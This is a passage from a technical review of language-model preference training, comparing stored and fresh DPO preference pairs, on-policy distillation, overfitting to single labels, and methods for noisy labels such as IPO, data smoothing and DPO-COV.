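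The experiment by Tang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the proof by Huang and colleagues that offline training on the data from an online run converges to the best policy. The proof assumes an offline method with built-in pessimism, true preference labels and a large enough dataset, whereas the experiment used plain IPO and labels from a proxy model. Training with a pessimistic method on the shuffled data would show whether the choice of method explains the discrepancy.

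Song and colleagues' main mechanism also can't explain the whole gap. They show that offline training can let the KL divergence grow out of control, but Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, and the online ones still generally won more often. Poor coverage may still play a part, because two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference policy can put their probability on very different answers.

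For a team with a fixed dataset, the theory is most useful for finding where the reward model is likely to be wrong. The training code already computes the ratio of each new answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. An answer with a very high ratio and a high score may be a real improvement, or the reward model may have made an error like the one in the one-in-a-million example. The team can't tell which from the stored labels, so a few new human comparisons would be most valuable for these answers.

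## How much stored data to use, and when

A team that can generate fresh pairs still has to choose how many stored pairs to keep, and whether to train on them before the fresh ones, after them or in the same batches. Theory is little help in choosing the number, because the bound of Bose and colleagues penalises too large a share of stored pairs but depends on quantities that nobody can measure for a language model. Most practical guidance comes from experiments with DPO and from developers' published recipes.

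### Stored and fresh pairs in four orders

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ran two rounds of DPO in four orders: stored pairs twice, fresh pairs twice, stored then fresh, and fresh then stored. The stored data was UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs of answers from many different models. For a fresh round, the policy first wrote two new answers to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair, replacing the GPT-4 labels that come with UltraFeedback. The study therefore compares stored answers with fresh ones and does not test the value of old human labels.

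Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with Meta's training on human preferences, while Zephyr and Phi-2 started with only supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
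| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from fresh preference pairs and 3.1 from stored ones, while Zephyr gained 5.6 points from fresh pairs and 12.7 from stored ones. But after a round on stored pairs, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from fresh pairs and 3.0 from more stored ones. Zephyr ended at 33.3% when it trained on stored pairs first and 22.2% when it trained on fresh pairs first.

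Some of this may simply be because the second round on stored pairs seems to have repeated the same data, while a second round on fresh pairs always used new answers. Zephyr's short answers may also have contributed. They were initially less than half as long as Llama-3's, and one round on stored pairs more than doubled their length. A model that writes only short answers can't easily learn to write full ones from its own samples.

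### A two-stage explanation

Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, the policy has learned little about the labeller's preferences and rarely generates a good answer, so it needs diverse pairs that show what good and bad answers look like. In the second, it can already generate good answers and learns most from high-quality pairs close to the best it can do. By their account, Llama-3 started in the second stage, Zephyr entered it after a round of training on stored pairs, and Phi-2 never reached it.

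They tested the explanation by training Zephyr on pairs of answers written by Llama-3. These answers were off-policy for Zephyr and better than the stored ones, since GPT-4 preferred a random Llama-3 answer to the chosen stored answer in 59% of comparisons. They were also less diverse, meaning here that a model gave the two answers in a pair similar probabilities. In the first round, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from the Llama-3 pairs, far less than from the stored pairs. When it had already trained for a round on stored pairs, it gained 8.6 points from the Llama-3 pairs, far more than from another round on stored pairs.

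So another model's answers can also be useful in the second round. Zephyr still scored 4 points higher with its own answers than with Llama-3's, even though Llama-3 was slightly stronger at that point. That would fit Tang and colleagues' evidence that a policy learns best from answers it would currently write. Without the length correction, however, the two sources tied at 37%.

To decide which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues use a short test:

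1. Take 2,000 prompts that already have two stored answers, and let the current policy write two more.
2. Have PairRM compare each fresh answer with each stored one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. If the fresh answers win more than half of the comparisons, train on fresh pairs next. Otherwise, train on stored pairs.

The test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO over the full dataset. Before any training, fresh answers won 62% of the comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. The paper's formula for this score counts the stored answers' wins, but the printed values make sense only as the fresh answers' share. The test picked the better source in eight of the table's nine cases. It was also right in all six cases with two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, recommending stored pairs each time.

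The test measures only which answers the labeller prefers, not diversity, which is half of the explanation. Using it to choose between UltraFeedback and the Llama-3 pairs for Zephyr's first round would presumably mean picking the Llama-3 pairs, which were better written but less than half as useful.

Phi-2 gives the two-stage account little support. Stored pairs always beat fresh ones, as predicted, but all seven of Phi-2's win rates lie between 4.2% and 6.4%, and with 805 test prompts, each has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. If Phi-2 was in the stage where diverse pairs help most, it should have gained a lot from them, as Zephyr did, but it gained 0.2 points in the first round and 0.5 in the second. Perhaps the model was too weak to benefit from either source, a third possibility the account leaves out. Pythia-6.9B never exceeded a 3% win rate. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B is clearer,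 with 9.3% after two rounds on stored pairs and 5.8% after two on fresh ones.

Relying on a single labeller is a more general weakness, because PairRM both labelled the training pairs and determined the stage. In the one case the test got wrong, Zephyr had trained on fresh pairs, and PairRM preferred its new answers in 58% of comparisons. Yet the next round helped more with stored pairs (8.5 points) than with fresh ones (5.5). Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the fresh answers, because GPT-4 preferred them only 46% of the time. But GPT-4 compared a random fresh answer with the better of the two stored ones. An answer that beats the chosen one 46% of the time and the rejected one 70% of the time would win 58% of comparisons overall, so the two figures may be consistent, and the test's error remains unexplained.

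They acknowledge that a biased labeller would put the boundary in the right place only for its own preferences. Repeating the experiment with a second labeller would show how far the boundary moves. The loss also matters. With SLiC-HF, an alternative to DPO, Llama-3's score fell from 29% to 13% when fresh pairs followed stored ones, although the test had indicated that fresh pairs would be better.

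### Mixing the two in one run

A team can also mix stored and new pairs instead of using one before the other. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) ran ordinary DPO on equal parts stored pairs and pairs of the starting model's own answers. For each new pair, they took the model's best and worst answers to a prompt, as scored by a large Skywork reward model. Because all the new answers came from the starting model, a team could build the whole dataset before training begins.

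Every method in the table trained for one pass on the same number of pairs. The comparison includes HyPO and DPO-Mix-P, which samples its pairs from blends of the current and starting policies. The figures are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates.

| Method | Tulu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Tulu 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.5% | 24.4% | 8.5% | 24.4% |
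| DPO, stored pairs | 14.2% | 27.9% | 14.7% | 24.8% |
| DPO, own answers | 15.2% | 27.3% | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| HyPO | 18.1% | 27.9% | 18.2% | 27.2% |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.3% | 27.8% | 17.8% | 27.1% |
| SimpleMix | 20.6% | 29.4% | 21.1% | 29.1% |

SimpleMix did best in all four columns and on an average of eight other benchmarks. The abstract reports average advantages of 6.0 points over DPO on a single source and 3.1 points over the other two methods, but these figures match only the Tulu columns. For Llama 3.1, the advantages are 3.0 and 1.8 points.

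Li and Khashabi then varied the proportions while keeping the total number of pairs fixed, and an even split gave the best results with both models. They note that Ball and colleagues found the same for conventional reinforcement learning tasks. An even split is also a natural default for a team that doesn't know which source is better. But it isn't always best, since the best reset share in DR-PO's single runs was 1.

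The two studies got conflicting results with nearly the same model. Sun and colleagues' Llama-3 started at 24.6% and gained three times as much from its own answers as from UltraFeedback's, while Li and Khashabi's Llama 3.1 started at 24.4% and gained slightly more from UltraFeedback's. Both studies used the same prompts, benchmark and loss. They used different labellers, different ways of forming pairs and probably different training settings, which Li and Khashabi warn they could not search thoroughly. The gap between the two studies' results is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table.

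### Tasks with checkable answers and open-ended tasks

Stored and fresh pairs tied overall for Llama 3.1, but the results differed by task. Li and Khashabi sorted the AlpacaEval prompts by type and found that training on the model's own answers beat training on stored ones by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding. It did worse by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. Answer length did not explain these differences.

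One plausible reason is that a mathematical answer can fail at any step, so a model benefits from training on its own mistakes. A request for a story has many good answers, and responses collected from several models include more of them than one model would write. But the benchmark has only 805 prompts. A category with 100 of them would have a standard error of more than 4 points, so the figures for creative writing and recommendations are weak evidence on their own.

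Making the model's own answers more varied did not match the benefit of adding stored pairs when Li and Khashabi tried it with Llama 3.1. Sampling at higher temperatures, which makes unlikely words more common, gave win rates of 26–27%, and asking the model for a series of different answers gave 21%, compared with 29% for SimpleMix. The reward model also scored these varied answers much lower than the SimpleMix data. UltraFeedback's variety seems to help because some of the models that wrote its answers are good.

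Li and Khashabi compared four ways of selecting a subset of the stored pairs: by the total reward of the two answers, by the gap between their rewards, by how dissimilar they were, and by how likely the starting model was to write them. Selecting by total reward worked best at almost every subset size. Mixing the top 40% of stored pairs with an equal number of the model's own pairs worked better than the unfiltered mixture.

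### Good chosen answers matter most

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They gathered five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a Skywork reward model, and trained Tulu 3 8B on different combinations. Before this training, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
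|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, raising the quality of the chosen answer from low to best added nearly 11 points, while lowering the quality of the rejected answer from high to worst added about 3. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers fixed and widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers, the win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, although a wide gap is often said to make a pair useful. Better chosen answers with a similar gap added 7 to 9 points.

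Their theory treats the chosen and rejected answers as independent draws from two distributions, $p^+$ and $p^-$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose an answer is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones. With $\beta = 1$, DPO doubles its weight relative to an answer equally common in both. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies that weight by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. With a small $\beta$, the policy can do better than the average chosen answer by concentrating on the most favoured ones, but the formula doesn't let it discover good kinds of answers that are missing from the data.

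They also examined pairs that combine a stored chosen answer with a fresh rejected one. Training on these pairs is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Early in training, DPO gives every pair a weight of about one half, so the push away from the rejected answers is an average over the policy's own samples. For any policy, the average gradient of the log-probability over its own samples is zero. Only the pull towards the chosen answers remains, plus a weak KL penalty. The combined method reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback, and fine-tuning reached 35.8%. The method is worth using only if the stored answers are good enough to imitate.

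A few fresh answers did help when most of the rejected answers were still stored ones. With high-quality chosen answers, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% gave 39.2%. With low-quality chosen answers, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%, and 20% again did no better than 10%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics also improved slightly, but the truthfulness score fell by about 2 points when the chosen answers were high-quality.

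These gains are surprising because the quality of the rejected answer made little difference in the table. It may matter more that some rejected answers show the policy its own typical mistakes. Tang and colleagues likewise found that offline training worked best when the reference policy had written at least one answer in each pair. Pan and colleagues' results do not contradict SimpleMix's even split, because they did not test more than 20% on-policy data. They stayed within that limit partly because earlier work, including the Tülu 3 report, had warned that too much on-policy data can make training unstable.

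### What fresh pairs cost

Using half stored and half fresh pairs halves the work of generating and labelling new ones, and using only 10% fresh pairs removes most of it. Neither mixture reduces the compute needed to train on the pairs.

*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced both kinds of work with a method called DOTA, which runs in rounds and generates answers for only a small subset of the prompts. Earlier selection methods generate pairs for every prompt and then train on the most useful ones. *Less is More* (2025), for example, reached a length-corrected win rate of 55% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by training on 25% of the online pairs, but it still had to generate all of them.

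DOTA also measures a pair's value differently. Zhang and colleagues estimate how large an update the pair would cause, whereas many methods prefer pairs with a large gap in reward. The policy learns little from a pair with a large gap if it already strongly favours the right answer. In DPO, the size of the update depends on the log-ratios of both answers, which require running the policy and the reference model. The two models stay close together in online training, so DOTA leaves out the reference model and uses only how much more likely the policy is to write one answer than the other. This requires a single run of the policy.

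On models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, DOTA cut total computation to about a third of what training on every prompt required, with similar results across 13 tasks. An even mixture can't save as much, because it reduces only the computation for generation and labelling. A team could combine the two methods, for example by keeping stored pairs for open-ended prompts and sampling new responses for mathematics and code.

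Selecting data doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active selection with random choice in online DPO, over a range of models, datasets and judges, and found random choice hard to beat. A team should therefore check that a selection method beats a random subset of the same size before relying on it.

The largest developers seem willing to use a lot of computation to generate fresh samples. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026, took more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. For DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, the ratio was about 5%. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating samples, but most of these samples are for agentic and reasoning tasks, so the ratios are weak evidence of how much a developer would devote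 to preference pairs.

### What developers do with old preference data

In Anthropic's weekly training rounds in 2022, Bai and colleagues added each batch of new comparisons to the existing ones, trained new reward models on all of the data, and then trained new policies against those models. To check that the benefit did not come merely from having more data, they compared two policies whose reward models were trained on the same number of comparisons. One reward model was trained only on comparisons of early answers, while the other was trained on comparisons drawn equally from all three batches of Anthropic's helpfulness data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

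A third of the better dataset was still old, so the test supports adding new comparisons but doesn't show whether to drop the old ones. The new comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model matched 74% of the labels on early answers and 67% on the latest. As answers improve, the differences between them become more subtle, and a reward model trained only on early answers has had few examples of such differences to learn from.

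Meta also kept its old data for Llama 2. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and left them in the mixture throughout RLHF.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human annotations. In every round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but trained the policy with DPO on only the latest batches. This fits the evidence above. A reward model has to judge many kinds of answer, so broad data helps it, whereas a policy trained with DPO learns best from answers close to its own.

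The older pairs still influenced the policy indirectly, through the reward model. For each prompt, the latest model wrote between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best one for the next round of supervised fine-tuning. Meta also let annotators edit the answer they preferred to improve it, which produced a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. Neither reward model training nor DPO used pairs in which the preference was only slight or marginal.

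Other developers in 2024 trained on stored pairs first and then on fresh ones. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes running DPO on a prepared dataset, then two more rounds on new pairs. In each new round, the latest model wrote 16 answers per prompt and a reward model chose the pair. Training on stored pairs before fresh ones also worked best for Zephyr. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe a different sequence for open recipes such as Tülu 3. These recipes start with supervised fine-tuning, then use DPO, and then switch to fresh samples for reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

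Some recent models are still trained with an offline preference stage. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes using DPO directly after supervised fine-tuning. The developers built separate datasets for their 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, which would be sensible if preference pairs work best when they suit a particular model. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes an offline stage before several rounds of reinforcement learning. This stage combines the DPO loss with a second loss computed on each answer separately. Its labels depend on whether an answer was correct, so it reuses no human preferences.

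### On-policy distillation

In several of the most advanced recipes of 2026, the final model doesn't train on preference pairs. Developers first train a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, coding or chat, and then train one model to match all of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe this approach. Lambert traces the use of several specialists as teachers to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists the latest GPT models among those that use it.

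The matching step is on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes an answer and a teacher model grades every token. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, compares this to a chess coach who comments on each of a player's own moves. Because the student trains on its own answers, it learns from the situations it gets into, which a teacher's answers rarely cover. This also avoids the mismatch that makes old answers less useful. Grading every token gives much more detailed feedback than the single score used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

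*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives the details for NVIDIA's October model. If the student $\pi_S$ writes token $y_t$ after the text $c_t$, and $\pi_T$ is the teacher for that kind of prompt, the advantage of the token is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gives it 10%, the advantage is $\log 4$, or about 1.4, and the update makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the advantage is −1.4. Where the two models agree, nothing changes. On average, these updates reduce the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher at each position in the student's own answers.

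NVIDIA distilled several teachers into the Super model in two stages. Some skills improved within a few steps and then declined, so the first stage focused on skills that improved quickly and the second on slower ones, including chat. The teacher for human preferences supplied 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second. In the second stage, a frozen copy of the student replaced the reasoning and agentic teachers to keep the student from losing what it had just learned. Older recipes often mix old data into new training for the same purpose.

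On-policy distillation has taken over the last step, in which a developer combines what a model has learned about preferences with its other skills. Developers still need preference data to train the preference teacher. NVIDIA trained that teacher mainly with RLHF, on a blend that included newly collected preference data. Human judgements therefore pass through a reward model and then a teacher before reaching the final model, which can inherit errors from either.

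The teacher's training also used stored answers. The reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, whereas for the earlier Nemotron 3 Ultra it had compared the policy's answers with one another. A team needs to generate the fixed answer only once per prompt, and the standard stays the same throughout training. But the team would need a stronger answer once the policy beat this one nearly every time, for the reason that Chen and colleagues identified.

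## Overfitting to the stored labels

A preference label records one person's choice on one occasion. A model overfits when it learns the random quirks of these choices as if they were general preferences. The more often it trains on the same labels, the more chances it has to overfit.

### Why one label is not enough

Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and seven prefer A. If $u$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

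$$-0.7\,\log\sigma(u) - 0.3\,\log\sigma(-u)$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(u) = 0.7$, which gives a gap of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. The three dissenting votes keep the gap from growing further. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the general result for DPO that the best gap is $\log(p/(1-p))$ when a share $p$ of people prefer A.

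Most preference pairs have only one label, so the data can't show disagreement about them. If the one labeller chose A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$, which keeps falling as the gap $u$ grows and has no minimum. Suppose the gap starts at zero and each pass over the data increases it by the size of the gradient. It reaches 0.5 after one pass, 2.3 after ten and 4.6 after a hundred. The predicted share of people who prefer A rises from 62% to 91% and then 99%, although the true share is still 70%. There is also a 30% chance that the one labeller prefers B, in which case training widens the gap in the wrong direction.

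A neural network can't adjust each gap separately, because all the pairs share its parameters. On the first pass, the network hasn't yet trained on the pair whose label it is predicting, so it can rely only on patterns in earlier pairs. On later passes, it can also lower the loss by memorising individual pairs.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show in *Iterative Data Smoothing* how a single label can make training produce a bad policy. In their example, one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. The best answer is compared with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, a fully trained reward model gives it an infinitely higher reward than the best answer, and a policy trained on these rewards will choose it. With ten such answers, each compared once with the best, the chance that at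 least one wins is 96%.

### How the error reaches the policy

In the PPO pipeline, the error passes through the reward model's scores. The best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the gap between their scores. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by 2.3 and a gap of 4.6 by about 100. A stronger KL penalty reduces the effect of the error as long as the scores are finite.

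With DPO, the policy itself has to produce the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if one answer wins every recorded comparison with another, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. An answer can easily win every comparison by chance. If 80% of people prefer it, three labellers will all choose it about half of the time.

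They suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because teams regularise the reward model, so it never fits the labels perfectly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. However, the preference models in Tang and colleagues' experiments classified their training pairs more accurately than the offline policies did. Those policies used IPO rather than DPO, and accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a model scores the two responses, but the result suggests that a separate reward model can fit the labels at least as closely as a policy does.

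Using the same pairs to train a reward model and to run DPO exposes the policy to both kinds of error. The reward model is then a poor check on the policy, because the two may have learned the same mistakes.

### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to keep the KL penalty effective even when the labels are unanimous. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard objective rewards the log-odds of winning a comparison, so raising an answer's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO rewards the probability itself, so the first increase counts for 0.9 percentage points and the second counts for 41.

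Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and one of them always wins. The best IPO policy gives the winner 62% with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% with $\beta = 0.1$, while the best DPO policy gives it 100% in both cases.

IPO still overfits to a single label, but by a limited amount. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best log-ratio gap under IPO is 2 for the seven-to-three vote and 5 for a single label. Under DPO, the gaps are 8.5 and infinity. If the single label is wrong, IPO trains towards a gap of 5 in the wrong direction.

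The fixed target also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO amplifies weak preferences and dampens strong ones, because every pair has the same target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the target may also be too small to overcome the reference policy's bias. If the reference policy makes the rejected answer 3,000 times as likely as the chosen one, a log-ratio gap of 5 still leaves it about 20 times as likely.

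Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible answers. The best evidence from language models is Agarwal and colleagues' summarisation experiment, in which DPO's performance collapsed as its gaps widened but IPO's did not. Tang and colleagues' IPO policies still over-optimised, so *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) overstates the case when it says IPO resolves DPO's over-optimisation.

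### Iterative data smoothing

Another remedy is to stop early. Zhu and colleagues prove that in a simple model where all rewards start equal, one gradient step gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their example, the best answer gets a net score of about 460, while the third answer, which is compared only once, can get at most 1 and so can't rank first. The scores are still inaccurate, however, because the second answer gets about −460, far below the third, even though their true rewards are equal.

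Iterative data smoothing aims to allow longer training. After each pass, it moves every label towards the reward model's own prediction. If $p$ is the label, written as the probability that the first answer is better, the update is

$$p \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Suppose the original label is 1, the model predicts 60% after the first pass, and $\alpha = 0.7$. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The best gap for this new label is about 0.94, whereas the best gap for the original label was infinite.

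In theory, the model learns common comparisons quickly, before their labels have changed much. It learns rare ones slowly, so their labels drift towards 50% and the gap stays small. But this works only for a limited time, because the equations that Zhu and colleagues use to describe the process have a single resting point, at which the model has no preference between any two answers. A team therefore still has to decide when to stop training.

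Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and its scores counted as the true reward. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes, while the smoothed models' test loss kept falling. The team then trained a small policy with PPO against the best checkpoint of each kind, so the smoothed model was compared with an ordinary one that had the benefit of early stopping. With the ordinary reward model, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, but with the smoothed one it kept rising.

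The experiments used $\alpha = 0.7$, whereas the theorem requires labels to change very little over the whole run, so the theory doesn't explain the result. The noise was also purely random, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that biases in human judgement may contribute to over-optimisation too. Smoothing would not remove a bias that the model has already learned.

### Five passes with DPO and HyPO

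Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for five passes over the summarisation pairs, using either DPO or HyPO. They ran each method three times and measured the KL divergence from the reference policy on 300 validation examples. The models trained with HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy. The researchers interpret this as evidence that HyPO reduces overfitting.

The result is weak evidence about overfitting. HyPO directly penalises the KL divergence, so a smaller divergence mainly confirms that the penalty works. A policy can also move far from the reference policy because it has learned to write better answers, or stay close while memorising labels. Measuring overfitting would require comparing the loss on training pairs with the loss on held-out pairs, and checking answer quality after each pass. Song and colleagues do not report these measurements for the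 five-pass runs.

Other results suggest that a second pass is usually safe. It did not harm Llama-3 or Zephyr in Sun and colleagues' experiments, and it helped on Swamy and colleagues' summarisation task.

### When both answers become less likely

Overfitting can also make the chosen answer less likely, which DPO's loss allows as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. Similar answers share most of the network's parameters, so an update that lowers the rejected answer's probability can also lower the chosen answer's. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair.

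An example from Song and colleagues shows how DPO can shift probability to an answer that never appears in the data. It has three answers, A, B and C, with B's features halfway between those of A and C. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, the data compares only A and B, and DPO with $\beta = 1$ learns that B is better than A by 1. Because the policy is linear in the features, it must then also rate C as better than B by 1.

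| Learned gap between B and A | A (rejected) | B (chosen) | C (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 2.3 | 1% | 9% | 90% |

This is harmless if C is the best answer. But suppose A, B and C are the short, medium and very long summaries from the earlier example. DPO would learn the same policy from the same labels, and that policy would usually write very long summaries, which readers like least. Only a comparison that includes C could distinguish the two cases.

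Repeated passes over the stored data make overfitting more harmful. If the true gap is 1 and overfitting widens it to 2.3, the chosen answer's probability falls from 24% to 9%. When chosen answers become less likely, a team should sample from the policy and check which answers have replaced them.

### How many labels are wrong?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five preference datasets. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and 48% in SHP, whose labels come from Reddit votes.

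The two highest figures are probably not error rates. If 39% of Anthropic's labels were random mistakes, even a perfect judge would agree with only 61% of them, yet Bai and colleagues' reward model did better than that on held-out helpfulness comparisons. The figures may be high because Pan, Yang and colleagues treat reward modelling as scoring each answer on its own, and it is often impossible to tell from one answer whether a labeller preferred it to another.

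Reward models can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer. A model trained with half of the labels replaced at random averaged 75.7%.

When many labels support the same pattern, random errors weaken it without reversing it. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, and 20% of labels are flipped at random. A then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the reward gap that best fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0. Errors do more harm when only a few labels support a pattern, because there are fewer correct labels to outweigh them. Biases that labelers share, such as a preference for long answers, don't average out no matter how many labels a team collects.

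### Correcting for a known error rate

If a team knows the share $f$ of labels that are flipped, it can correct the DPO loss for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO. Writing $\ell(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$ for the ordinary loss at a reward gap $u$, it is

$$\frac{(1-f)\,\ell(u) - f\,\ell(-u)}{1-2f} \;=\; \ell(u) - \frac{f}{1-2f}\,u$$

This removes the bias from flipped labels when averaged over many labels, but it makes overfitting worse for a pair with only one label. If $f = 0.1$, the last term is $-0.125u$, so the loss falls without limit as the gap widens. In ordinary DPO, by contrast, a pair's gradient shrinks toward zero as the gap widens.

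Label smoothing instead adds the loss for the reversed label, minimising $(1-f)\,\ell(u) + f\,\ell(-u)$. With $f = 0.1$, the loss for a single label is lowest at a gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. But a finite gap doesn't guarantee better answers. In *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), DPO with label smoothing did worse than plain DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons after one pass over the data.

### DPO-COV

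Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, propose a method that doesn't need to know the error rate. DPO-COV makes three changes to DPO:

- Each pair gets its own noise term $\xi_i$, which shifts the reward gap and can explain away a label that doesn't fit. A penalty of $\lambda|\xi_i|$ keeps most of these terms at zero.
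- An added imitation term raises the probability of chosen answers, which discourages the policy from moving towards answers outside the data.
- A length term makes the policy less likely to learn that longer answers are better.

In DPO, a pair's weight approaches 1 when the policy strongly disagrees with the label. Solving for the best value of the noise term $\xi_i$ shows that DPO-COV caps this weight at $\lambda$. If the policy's margin for a pair is −3, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.95, and DPO-COV with $\lambda = 0.7$ gives it 0.7. DPO-COV therefore limits the influence of a suspicious label but still trains the policy toward it.

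The main theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and that the data covers the best policy. Leaving out constants,

$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; (G^2+1)\,e^{R}\,\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i |\xi_i^\star| + \log M}{N}}$$

where $G$ measures coverage, $N$ is the number of pairs, $M$ reflects the number of candidate reward functions, and $\xi_i^\star$ is the true noise in each label. The shortfall shrinks at the usual rate of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ only if the total noise grows no faster than $\log N$. If a fixed share of the labels is corrupted, the total noise grows in proportion to $N$ and the bound stops shrinking. The theorem thus covers a few bad labels in a large dataset, but not a dataset where a quarter of the labels are wrong.

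Chen, Li and colleagues nevertheless tested that case by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 pairs, first with the original labels and then with 25% of them changed. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Original labels | 25% changed |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 4.92% | 4.92% |
| DPO | 6.29% | 6.03% |
| Noise term only | 7.04% | 6.80% |
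| Imitation term only | 5.50% | 5.92% |
| Length term only | 7.30% | 6.38% |
| DPO-COV (all three) | 7.61% | 6.50% |

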